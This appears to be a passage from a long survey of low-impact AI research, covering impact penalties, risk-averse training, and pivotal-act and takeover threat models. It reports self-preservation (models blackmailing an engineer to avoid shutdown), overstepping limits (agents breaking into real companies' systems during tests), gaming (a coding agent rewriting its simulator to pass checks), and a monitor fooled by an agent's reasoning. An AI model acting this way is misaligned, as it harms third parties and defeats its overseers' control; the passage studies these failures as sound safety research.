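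Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, each built around one side effect. The agent received a reward of 1 for completing its task. If it caused the side effect, the researchers subtracted 2 from its score, but the agent never saw this deduction.

| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP, learning by trial and error | AUP, planning ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
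| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Bumping into a person | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Disabling the off switch | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | passes | passes | passes | passes |

Surprisingly, the auxiliary rewards contained no information about which side effects mattered. Each one gave every possible state a random score between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues used 30 of these rewards by default, but five were enough.

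This supports Turner's idea that an agent that stays able to pursue random goals will usually stay able to pursue the right one. Once the crate is stuck in a corner, the agent can no longer reach any state where the crate is elsewhere, and most random rewards give high scores to some of those states.

The only version that passed all five tests had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead, which no robot in an ordinary building could do. The version that learned by trial and error spent 4,000 of its 6,000 training episodes exploring at random, and the researchers tested it on the same level it had trained on. It also needed a discount factor close to 1, because with a low one its attainable utilities depended so much on its immediate surroundings that the penalty discouraged it from walking around.

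Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains. If they were right, those two changes mattered more in these worlds than the switch from reachability to attainable utility.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, worked out what such an agent should do if its operators will reveal the correct goal later. Until then, it should balance its average reward over the possible goals against the power it will have when they reveal it. This explains why preserving options is useful, but it also gives the agent a reason to gain power. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing a world with people might use that power to prevent the correction of its goal. The case for avoiding side effects therefore doesn't by itself support a penalty on gains in power,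 and can conflict with one.

### SafeLife

Side effects are very easy to measure in a gridworld with one crate. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced harder tests based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent that adds a single cell next to a stable pattern can set off changes that spread well beyond the pattern. The paper concluded that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

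*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks with randomly generated levels, using only one randomly chosen auxiliary reward. The agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with modest extra computation. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, avoiding side effects didn't reduce performance on the intended task.

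This is good evidence that AUP isn't limited to tiny worlds, and it weakens the worry that designers would need a long list of carefully chosen auxiliary rewards. It is much weaker evidence that AUP limits power-seeking, since a SafeLife agent has no operators to deceive and nothing resembling a world to take over. Turner's thesis likewise presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact, and states that the thesis offers no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

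### Adjusting the penalty after each failure

In these experiments the researchers chose λ in advance. Overman and Bayati let it change while a language-model agent works. At each step t, the agent picks the action with the highest u − λₜI. Here I adds up how far each overseer's score for the action differs from its score for a cautious default. The system then observes a loss ℓₜ, between 0 for no harm and 1 for a full violation, and updates the weight:

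λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − τ)

The operators choose τ, the rate of violations they will accept, and η, which sets how quickly λ changes. With τ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a full violation raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless steps therefore offset one full violation, so λ stays level on average when one step in ten is a full violation and the rest are harmless.

Let λ̄ be a weight so high that the agent always chooses the default. Overman and Bayati prove that

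average loss up to step t ≤ τ + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/(t + 1)

The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces, but it takes many steps to become useful. If λ̄ is 2 and λ starts at 0, the last term is 21/(t + 1). With a target of 10%, the bound on violations is 31% after 100 steps and 10.2% after 10,000.

The method did better than this in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text game from a collection that tests whether agents behave ethically while pursuing rewards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the actions at each step, usually about five, by how well they served the game's goals. Five overseers running on a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the same actions for concerns such as honesty and harm to others. The default was the action with the fewest ethical violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

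| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the default | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a 10% target, the agent committed about half as many violations as without a penalty and lost little reward. The five-point difference is smaller than the reported spread in either condition. In a separate coding test, weaker models also kept a stronger agent's rate of harmful work close to the chosen target, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

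The game made one part of the problem easy, because the experimenters could identify the least harmful action at every step and use it as the default. The theorem assumes that the default never causes loss. It also assumes that every other action has some measured impact, so the theorem gives no protection against a subagent with a measured impact of zero.

If a harmful action has a small but positive measured impact, preventing it may require a large λ. Suppose leaving the default can raise u by at most 1. If every harmful action has a measured impact of at least 0.5, a λ of 2 is enough to prevent them all. But if the overseers barely notice some harmful action and its measured impact is only 0.01, λ may have to be 100, which would probably stop most useful work too.

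Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate doesn't suit extremely rare catastrophes. The method lowers λ after every harmless step, so it keeps relaxing until something goes wrong. That is sensible when the failure is a lie told to a character in a game, but after a world-ending mistake there would be no later steps in which to be more careful.

Setting τ to zero doesn't fully solve this. λ then never falls, but the bound still allows total losses of up to (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1, which is 21 full violations in the example above. To be sure of preventing every full violation, the operators would have to start with λ so high that the agent always chose the default, which would almost never be a pivotal act.

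Slow feedback weakens the guarantee further, and some effects of a pivotal act might take years to appear. If losses can take up to D steps to appear, the numerator of the bound increases by D. A delay of up to 1,000 steps raises the limit after 10,000 steps from 10.2% to 20.2%.

### Penalising harmful favours

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) studied a side effect of one agent helping another. Two language-model agents, Alice and Bob, work on separate programming tasks and own different files. If Alice needs a change to one of Bob's files, she is supposed to ask a reviewer, who checks that it won't harm anyone else. When the reviewer becomes unavailable, Bob often makes the change for her. He has permission to edit his own files, but the change may break the work of a team that had no chance to object.

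The researchers tried several remedies on GPT-6 Luna, with 20 runs of ten tasks each. In every task, the obvious change would harm the absent team, but there was a safe alternative. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Tasks with a harmful favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% |
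| Report of errors and recently edited files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21% |
| Report of the exact change that caused the errors | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, but it also made the agents less helpful, and the agents who needed changes completed fewer of their tasks. Giving agents reports on what had gone wrong reduced harm almost as much, and they helped each other more often than before. This may be because an agent can learn from a report what to do differently, whereas it can also avoid a penalty by doing less. For a pivotal act, though, the first report might come too late to prevent harm.

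In another test, Choudhury and colleagues told agents to edit only what their own tasks required. The favours stopped completely. The owners still finished their own work, but the agents that depended on them couldn't finish theirs.

The choice of model made a larger difference than the penalty did. Without any remedy, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in at most 1.4% of its favours on such tasks because it often found the safe alternative. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 42.5% to 75.2% of its favours, depending on which tasks the agents had seen first. The models had the same instructions, but how developers had made them affected how they treated third parties.

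### What a penalty teaches

The theory of AUP describes an agent that tries to maximise R − λI. Turner came to think that this description can be misleading about trained systems. In a footnote to their 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues suggest thinking of reward as reinforcing whatever computation led to it during training. They think this view fits policy gradient methods especially well, which adjust a system directly towards behaviour that scored well.

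An impact penalty changes an agent's behavior during training, but the agent may not adopt low impact as a goal. If a robot loses points for pushing crates into corners, it will learn to do so less often. It may have learned to keep its options open, or only to leave crates alone. Its training score would be the same in either case, but a robot that has only learned about crates might still push barrels into corners.

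This makes Armstrong's subagent somewhat less worrying, because an agent that isn't trying to minimise I has no special reason to look for ways around it. But it also removes the main reason to expect the limit to hold in new situations, because a proof about the best policy for R − λI provides little evidence about a system that training has only pushed toward that policy.

In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) found something like the crate problem in small language models. They trained the models as office assistants with 18 tools and taught them to ask before doing anything irreversible, such as deleting an event or sending an email. One model's success rate rose from 53% to 99% on tasks like those in training. On an online shopping site with unfamiliar tools, it rose from 74% to 83%.

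The model worked efficiently with the new tools but lost much of its habit of asking first, because it had connected the habit to the names of particular tools. Labeling tools as destructive helped only a little. An AI that learned to be careful while running offices might likewise keep more of its competence than its caution when given a much larger task.

### From small gambles to enormous ones

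The case for risk-averse AI depends on risk aversion generalizing even further, from the small gambles developers can afford to offer in training to a chance of seizing most of the world's resources.

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then gave it choices between a fairly likely modest payment, labelled "Cooperate", and a less likely but astronomically large one, which stood for rebellion.

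Before training, the model chose to cooperate in about 2% of the astronomical cases. Training on worked examples of risk-averse answers raised this to around 70%, training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%, and steering the model's internal activations raised it to 39%. Other models showed similar effects. The training used small sums, so the preference carried over, at least in part, across 98 orders of magnitude.

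It is still far from what the proposal needs. If an AI cooperated 70% of the time and its choices were independent, it would have less than a 3% chance of cooperating ten times in a row. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the risk aversion isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

A model might also have learned how to answer this kind of question without acquiring a general preference. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to teach risk aversion as part of a model's character. They described an AI that values each additional resource less than the last, and trained models to behave as if they were always given this description. The training used open-ended situations and left out the multiple-choice gambles used in the test.

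They then changed the form of the test, for example by placing the decision inside a longer task or requiring the model to act through a tool. Their best versions of two Qwen models made the intended choice in 90% and 95% of cases on average, while versions trained on sample answers did so in only 46% to 57%. When there was no list of options, the versions trained on sample answers often repeated the format of those answers and put the whole budget on the gamble.

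With two Gemma models, training on sample answers worked as well as training on the character description, or better, in the altered tests. The larger Gemma model trained on the character description was also too cautious in every case that tested its exact degree of risk aversion. The intended agent would value a coin flip for $100 at about $38, so it should prefer the flip to a certain $37 but not to a certain $39.

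Character training also had the side effect of making all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. This could complicate Thornley and MacAskill's plan to pay an AI years later, once people can judge its work, because an impatient AI would demand much higher pay. Dhoot and colleagues found smaller or less consistent changes in power-seeking and the desire to survive.

Some leading models already become more cautious as stakes rise. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of a gamble's expected value to avoid risk at the lowest stakes and roughly 15% at $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at the lowest stakes but would give up about 8% at $10 million. Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes.

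This is the right direction, but the discount is tiny compared with what the proposal calls for. An AI with a 15% discount would value an even chance of $20 million at about $8.5 million. With α = 0.01, the risk-averse AI that Thornley and MacAskill describe would value the same gamble at about $69. The results also show that a model's behaviour with small sums can be a poor guide to its behaviour with large ones, even when the model isn't trying to deceive its testers.

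### Teaching the reasons for a limit

Anthropic's experiments on its own models suggest that better training may generalize further. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) tested models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could protect itself or its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced its rate of misbehavior only to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's reasons and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

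The best results came from training on conversations quite different from the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. This training matched the best results from dilemmas similar to the test with about 1/28 as much data, and the model also did better on a broader audit. Training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which states how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The gains from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

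Kutasov and colleagues also found that training directly on cases like the test could improve the test score without improving behaviour on separate audits. They consider this risky because the problem remains and developers have lost a way to detect it. Similarly, an AI trained on thousands of examples of avoided side effects might pass all of its developers' side-effect tests but have learned very little about avoiding side effects elsewhere.

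Teaching an AI why large unwanted changes are bad might work better. This approach would be closer to Christiano's idea of learning what people object to than to a formula for I. It would mean giving up the hope of limiting impact without relying on human values, and it would not come with a proof.

Results in Anthropic's models have been uneven. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, where it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a different name.

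### When agents left their tests

Real accidents have since shown how agents behave when a task's boundaries are unclear. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a hidden piece of information. They were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access.

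Anthropic found no sign in the four incidents that the models were pursuing any goal beyond solving the exercise. The models didn't coordinate with other agents or hide what they had done, and one repeatedly tried to give up. Anthropic mainly criticized them for pursuing the task recklessly and for interpreting evidence about their surroundings in a biased way. This looks more like the broom that floods the workshop in Yudkowsky's example than like an AI seizing power for its own ends.

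None of the instructions had said which systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic tested how much this mattered by replaying the moment when Claude Opus 4.7 had found a real company's website. The model acted against the site in about 69% of replays, and adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced the rate to about 23%, and a firm message from the operator reduced it to zero.

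For that model, clearly stating the task's scope was a very effective limit. Claude Mythos 5 was more worrying, because stronger signs that its surroundings were real made it more willing to admit that it might do harm but barely changed what it did until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulation of its incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's checks before release hadn't revealed a problem this serious.

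An impact penalty might not have helped much, because the agent has to predict its own impact. Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. If an agent puts the chance that a system is real at 1%, its expected penalty for damaging that system is only a hundredth of what it should be. An agent eager to finish a task can therefore escape the penalty by persuading itself that the damage won't be real, without finding a loophole in the formula.

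Having a separate checker estimate the impact would help with this. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them the same outputs without the work that led to them. This supports Yudkowsky's advice to separate planning from checking. But one of Anthropic's new monitors, which read the agent's reasoning, would have missed the incident because the reasoning convinced it that nothing was real. The checker would need to look at the evidence without relying on the agent's explanation.

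## Is there a limit that allows a pivotal act and rules out catastrophe?

Even if designers had an accurate impact measure, an agent that couldn't get around it, and a way of training the agent to respect it everywhere, they would still have to choose the penalty weight λ or the budget B. If the limit is too strict, the AI does nothing useful, and if it is too loose, the AI may choose a catastrophe. Turner worked out when there is a safe range between these extremes. His result is encouraging for ordinary tasks, but for a pivotal act the range may not exist.

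### Relaxing the penalty in small steps

Turner's method starts with a very high λ and lowers it slowly until the AI does something useful. Each time the AI changes its plan, the new plan has a higher u and a higher impact I than the old one. If these increases are Δu and ΔI, the AI switches when λ falls below Δu/ΔI. Turner proves that the AI never returns to a plan it has left. At a low enough λ, the AI picks the plan with the highest u, as it would with no penalty.

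The operators are safe if useful plans appear well before catastrophic ones. Turner calls this gap a buffer. Suppose the AI will have switched to a reasonable plan by the time λ falls to λ₁, and cannot choose a catastrophic one until λ falls to λ₂. There is an α-buffer if λ₁ is at least (1 + α)λ₂. With a 2-buffer, λ₁ is at least three times λ₂, so operators who halve λ at each step will try at least one value between them, though a group in a race might be tempted to take bigger steps.

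Turner's theorem gives a condition that guarantees a buffer. Let u run from 0 to 1, and let doing nothing have no impact. The reasonable plans score between u_low and u_high and have an impact of at most I_ok, while every catastrophe has an impact of at least I_cat. There is an α-buffer if

(I_cat / I_ok) × (u_high − u_low) ≥ 1 + α

The proof compares two thresholds for λ. Once λ is below (u_high − u_low)/I_ok, the best reasonable plan beats every plan that scores less than u_low, even one with no impact. A catastrophe scores at most 1, so it can't beat doing nothing until λ is below 1/I_cat. Dividing one threshold by the other gives the left side of the condition.

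In Turner's example, catastrophes have at least ten times the impact of reasonable plans, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by 0.3 in u. Since 10 × 0.3 = 3, there is a 2-buffer. If I_ok is 10 and I_cat is 100, the AI has switched to a reasonable plan by the time λ falls to 0.03, and it can't choose a catastrophe until λ falls to 0.01.

The true gap is usually wider, because by then the catastrophe has to beat a reasonable plan and not just inaction. If every reasonable plan scores at least 0.4, a catastrophe can add at most 0.6 to u, at a cost of at least 90 more units of impact. The AI then won't choose it until λ is below about 0.0067, which widens the gap to a factor of 4.5. (Turner calls this a 4.5-buffer, but by his own definition it is a 3.5-buffer.)

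This result is useful because the operators need only a lower limit on the ratio of impacts and a rough idea of how well reasonable plans score. They don't have to list the AI's possible plans or know how badly u overrates a catastrophe. Turner accepts that the operators' estimate of the ratio would be informal.

The buffer is relative, so operators can't use it to choose a starting value of λ. A team that started at an arbitrary value, such as λ = 1, might already have λ low enough to allow a catastrophe. Turner suggests starting where the penalty for the impact of making one paperclip would equal the value of the whole task, then raising the allowance, 1/λ, by one paperclip's impact at a time. If a paperclip has an impact of 0.1, there are more than 600 settings between λ = 0.03 and λ = 0.01.

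Armstrong and Levinstein were less hopeful about this approach. They imagined an AI that does nothing for the first million steps its operators take, then chooses a dangerous plan on the next. Turner's theorem rules that out if the ratio of impacts is high enough, but they gave a reason to think it might not be. When people learn that an AI has done something, the news may spread and affect economic policy, philosophy and the future development of AI. If the AI can foresee this, anything it visibly does will have a large impact. Suppose the news adds 200 to the impact of every plan except doing nothing. The reasonable plan and the catastrophe in the example then have impacts of 210 and 300, and the left side of Turner's condition falls from 3 to about 0.43, so the theorem no longer guarantees a buffer.

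### An ordinary task and a pivotal act compared

A pivotal act puts the same pressure on the ratio, even if news doesn't matter. In an example with invented numbers, one AI has to design a better battery, and another has to stop every dangerous AI project in the world. In both cases, the best acceptable plan scores 0.7, while taking over the world scores 1 and has an impact of 120. Designing the battery has an impact of 10, and the pivotal act has an impact of 100.

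| λ | What the battery AI does | What the pivotal AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | nothing | nothing |
| 0.05 | designs the battery (0.20) | nothing |
| 0.01 | designs the battery (0.60) | nothing |
| 0.008 | designs the battery (0.62) | takes over (0.04) |
| 0.005 | designs the battery (0.65) | takes over (0.40) |
| 0.002 | takes over (0.76) | takes over (0.76) |

The numbers in brackets are values of u − λI. The battery AI behaves well for any λ between about 0.0027 and 0.07, so its operators could overshoot the minimum by a factor of 20 and still be safe. The pivotal AI never carries out the pivotal act. The takeover gains it more per unit of impact, so as λ falls, the takeover becomes better than doing nothing at 0.0083, before the act does at 0.007.

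With modest changes to the numbers, the AI would choose the act at some values of λ. This would happen if the takeover had an impact above 143, and at 186 the top of the safe range for λ would be twice the bottom. If the act scored 0.9 instead of 0.7, the AI would choose it for λ between 0.005 and 0.009. And if the operators could write u so that a takeover scored no better than the act, the AI would prefer the act to a takeover at any positive λ. But they would then have to describe what is wrong with a takeover, which the limit on impact was meant to make unnecessary.

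The comparison assumes that the highest-scoring plan is a catastrophe. Thorstad concludes that all the arguments for expecting capable agents to pursue their goals to the point of catastrophe face significant obstacles. He may well be right about the battery AI, but the assumption is more plausible for the pivotal AI, because an AI that ruled the world could make sure nobody else built a dangerous one.

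An impact budget does better here because, with any B from 100 up to just under 120, the pivotal AI can carry out the act but can't take over. Turner proves that a budget can select every plan that a penalty can, and sometimes plans that a penalty can't. He generally prefers a penalty because it tends to put catastrophes further away, but in this example no penalty selects the pivotal act.

The budget works only if the operators can measure impact very accurately. If their measurement is 10% too high for the act and 10% too low for the takeover, the measured impacts are 110 and 108, and any budget that allows the act also allows the takeover. The battery AI's operators could tolerate errors of almost 85% in both measurements.

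A budget of 100 also permits any disaster with an impact below 100. For example, cutting off a continent's electricity could stop some of the AI projects, with u = 0.6 and I = 80. Operators who slowly raised B from zero would then get the blackout before the pivotal act.

This depends on how much the impact of the act differs from that of the takeover. If they differed by a factor of ten, Turner's method would work for a pivotal act too. But both, by definition, change the long-run future enormously, so a measure that ignores whether the change is good will tend to score them similarly. A measure of the AI's own power might separate them better, because an AI could in principle destroy the chips, dismantle its tools and end up with no more power than it started with, though it would still need a great deal of power in the meantime.

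### Turner's concession

Turner doesn't expect AUP to allow a pivotal act. He argues that an AI that had to ensure, on its own, that the future was stable and reflected human values would need power, for example to stop unaligned superintelligences before they grew too strong. AUP would probably prevent it from gaining that power, because the penalty restricts well-intentioned agents as much as dangerous ones. Turner concludes that the idea of a "low-impact singleton" makes little sense, where a singleton is a single agent that controls the world.

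He still thinks people could get useful work from AUP agents. Even a badly specified reward carries some information about what people want, so an agent rewarded for paperclips will make some paperclips. People can also switch the agent off if they dislike its behavior, since it hasn't gained power over them. The agent would lose most of its power if switched off, so it has some reason to behave in ways they approve of. This argument supports using AUP in AI systems that assist people, while people remain responsible for securing the future.

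### Yudkowsky's argument against weak acts

Yudkowsky argues that no act is both weak enough for an AI to perform safely and strong enough to be pivotal. People can make an AI safe by making it weak, but a weak AI won't stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. If people could already stop every other laboratory, they wouldn't need an AI to do it. The AI must therefore be able to find methods that people haven't found and aren't close to finding.

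Yudkowsky doesn't think an AI could have that ability for only one purpose. A system that has learned to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, because the skill is the same. Likewise, an AI that can design machines to hunt down every GPU in the world could design machines to hunt down people. He says he wouldn't choose to melt the GPUs. He uses the example because it slightly overstates the power a pivotal act needs, and because people can quickly test a proposal for safe AI by asking how they would use it to shut down all the GPUs. In his experience, either the system couldn't do anything so powerful, or it would no longer be easy to make safe.

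Part of his evidence is that nobody has named a counterexample, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The claim that people would already have done anything a weak AI could do is also too hasty. Cost, lack of time or lack of political will may have stopped them, and an AI could help with these without being able to design weapons. The international halt that MIRI now supports needs no advanced AI. Yudkowsky replies that restraint by the leading companies only gains time unless progress in both chips and algorithms stops everywhere.

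Even if Yudkowsky is right, his argument applies to AIs that are safe because they are weak, while an impact limit is supposed to make a strong AI safe. He compares an AI carrying out a pivotal act to a nuclear reactor core, which is safe only while its designers' precautions keep working. His argument therefore implies that a limit would have to work the first time anyone relied on it, in a system capable of killing everyone, but it doesn't prove that every limit must fail.

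He also sets a surprisingly low standard for success. He would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A limit could meet this standard and still allow some terrible accidents, such as the earlier example of the blackout. But it would have to rule out the takeover, the plan whose impact is closest to that of the pivotal act.

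### Exempting the intended result

Operators might avoid the problem by not counting the results they asked for. Suppose 95 of the pivotal act's 100 units of impact come from stopping the AI projects and the consequences of stopping them. The takeover stops the projects too, so the exemption also removes 95 units from its impact. This leaves the act with an impact of 5 and the takeover with 25. The AI now carries out the act for any λ between 0.015 and 0.14, a comfortable range.

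The operators then need a rule for what to exempt. Yudkowsky considers exempting whatever follows from most ways of doing the task. For example, most ways of painting a car pink lead its owner to notice the colour, but very few lead to self-replicating paint machines. This rule doesn't mention human values, but he doubts that it captures the right idea. If an AI has to shut down a nuclear power station, it should release as little radioactivity as it can, even if a typical shutdown would release more.

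The rule looks worse for a pivotal act. Most ways of destroying the world's GPUs would also disable hospital scanners, so the rule would let the AI ignore that harm. And if most ways of stopping every AI project involve taking over the world, the rule would exempt the takeover.

Armstrong and Levinstein offer more precise exemptions. Suppose the AI's job is to send a message, O. They compare a world in which the AI sends O with a world in which the AI is off and the same message goes out anyway:

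I = the largest value of |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|, over all worlds w

As before, X is the event that the AI starts, and V_w is a long list of facts about world w. The comparison only makes sense if a backup device sends a random message whenever the AI is off, so that it has a tiny chance of producing O. The penalty then covers everything the AI does except what it does through the message. Armstrong and Levinstein stress that the message itself can still be very dangerous.

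Armstrong and Levinstein try to make it safer by exempting success instead of the whole message. In their example, an AI picks one of a thousand stocks, and if the AI is off, a device picks one at random. The operators make an announcement, A, if the chosen stock outperforms all the others. Replacing O with A in the formula requires the AI to leave the world looking much as it would if the operators had picked the best stock by luck. Such a lucky pick has a probability of 1/1000, so it is unlikely but not strange. They call this AI a "probability pump" because it makes a result that could have happened anyway much more likely.

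This is a clever solution for stocks, but a world in which people succeed at a pivotal act by luck could be very strange. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without the AI there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a treaty stops every dangerous AI project, and a 9 in 1,000 chance that a nuclear war does. If all the projects stop without the AI, there is a 90% chance that war stopped them. An AI that always succeeded through a treaty would therefore have an impact of 0.9, while one that caused a nuclear war in nine out of ten successes would have an impact of zero. The operators could refuse to announce success if there had been a war, but they would also have to think of every other terrible way to succeed.

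### Dividing the act between several AIs

Armstrong and Levinstein also describe how two AIs could have a large impact together even though each tries to have a small one. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and people have a laser that could deflect it. A single low-impact AI wouldn't aim the laser, because saving the world would be an enormous change. The operators therefore build two AIs, Alice to calculate the laser's x-coordinate and Bob to calculate its y-coordinate.

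Alice cares only about worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds, she wants to give the correct x-coordinate and otherwise have a low impact. The laser would miss without a y-coordinate, so giving the correct x-coordinate changes almost nothing. Escaping from her box would change a lot, so she doesn't do it. Bob reasons in the same way about worlds in which Alice is off. The operators almost always turn both on, so the laser gets both coordinates and hits the asteroid.

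Stopping the asteroid is close to a pivotal act, since it prevents the end of the world. The example shows that a penalty can allow an enormous benefit without a general exemption for good results. But the method works only if neither AI knows whether the other is on. If Alice and Bob were robots that could see each other, each would have to act as if the other were off despite watching it work. Armstrong and Levinstein expect them to invent complicated explanations for what they saw and become unpredictable. A system that had to find and melt GPUs around the world, possibly for years, would almost certainly notice its partner.

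Armstrong and Levinstein considered letting each AI learn a general idea of low impact from the worlds in which the other AI is off, and then apply it everywhere. But many different ideas fit those worlds, including "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on". People can see that this rule is unnatural, but Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to exclude all such rules.

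Alice and Bob could stay in their boxes and each design half of a machine for people to build. But half a blueprint could take many forms, which leaves room to hide something in it, whereas the x-coordinate has only one correct value. Alice doesn't care what happens when Bob is on, so she has no reason to make sure that her half is safe when combined with his. The halves also have to fit together, so each AI would need to predict the other's design or follow a detailed specification already written by somebody else.

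### Leaving the act to people

An AI could instead supply a plan, an invention or research results, and leave people to carry out the pivotal act. This fits Turner's idea of AIs that do useful work without gaining power. But if the impact measure counts what people do with the AI's output, a plan for a pivotal act has as much impact as the act. Leaving those effects out would mean the penalty no longer protects anyone from a bad plan.

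Yudkowsky doubts that people could make up for this by checking the plan themselves. They need the AI because it knows things about the world that they don't, so they can't work out everything its plan would do. In his example, someone in the thirteenth century could study every part of a correct design for an air conditioner and still not understand why cold air comes out.

However, this person could build the air conditioner and feel the cold air. People can often test things they could never have invented, which makes some kinds of help much safer than others. If an AI designed a device for scanning human brains, as in one of the pivotal acts Yudkowsky describes on Arbital, people could try the device on a mouse before using it on a person. The test wouldn't show that the design was harmless, but it would be much better than no test. People couldn't run a comparable test of a plan to disable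 every AI project at once.

In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed using AI to make progress on alignment. Ngo thought AIs would become much better than people at understanding the world before they became much better at seeking power. Human brains evolved in conditions that rewarded gaining power over others, but people could train an AI mainly on scientific problems that take a few hours or days. It might become an excellent scientist and still lose track of any plan that took months. Ngo also objected that talk of pivotal acts "builds in doom by default", because it assumes the world will end unless somebody takes one drastic step.

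Yudkowsky replied that alignment research would be among the most dangerous things to ask for, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. He thought it would be safer to have an AI design molecular machinery. The answer to a purely intellectual problem can still do harm, since people will act on it. He would have changed course at once if anyone had found a pivotal act that required only mathematical proofs, but he knew of none. A computer can check a proof, and an AI might find one by combining a vast number of shallow patterns without thinking about the outside world.

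Ngo's example of a knowledgeable system with little drive was GPT-3, a language model that soon became incoherent when writing a long text. More recent models are more persistent, as the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests showed. This weakens Ngo's hope that AI systems good at science would be poor at pursuing long plans, although the models in those tests were very persistent without any apparent wish for power.

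### How much capability is safe?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a mathematical reason to think that limiting an AI's capability can make a flawed objective useful. They consider an AI with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. In one example, an electricity company rewards a coding agent for reducing power cuts and passing safety tests in a simulator. Most power cuts happen because safety systems shut off equipment when a sensor reading is too high. The agent raises the thresholds for shutting off equipment, and rewrites the simulator to keep passing the tests. Power cuts become less frequent until a disastrous one occurs, which does more damage than an incompetent agent could have done.

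Marklund and colleagues first prove that an objective safe enough for an extremely capable AI must contain a vast amount of information about what people want, at least D/p bits. D grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, and p is the highest average chance that a capable AI could bring about any particular outcome. The designers need to describe roughly 1/p safe outcomes, because any one of them may turn out to be impossible. Marklund and colleagues suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to describe and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

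The proof assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about how good any other is. Another version lets the AI generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. Human preferences have much more structure than either version assumes, so the real requirement could be far smaller.

They then limit the AI with a penalty. In the notation used here, the AI maximises the expected value of u − λI, where I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It compares the AI's choice of plans with a default distribution P₀. (Marklund and colleagues multiply u by a factor instead of weighting the penalty, so their λ is 1/λ here.) The AI then chooses plan a with a probability proportional to

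P₀(a) × e^(u(a)/λ)

At a very high λ, the AI follows the default, and as λ approaches zero, it concentrates on the plans with the highest u. The default is the best choice possible without any knowledge of the environment or people's preferences. It is harmless but useless. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies on the floor. Developers already use similar limits when they keep a language model close to its earlier version during reinforcement learning or stop its training early.

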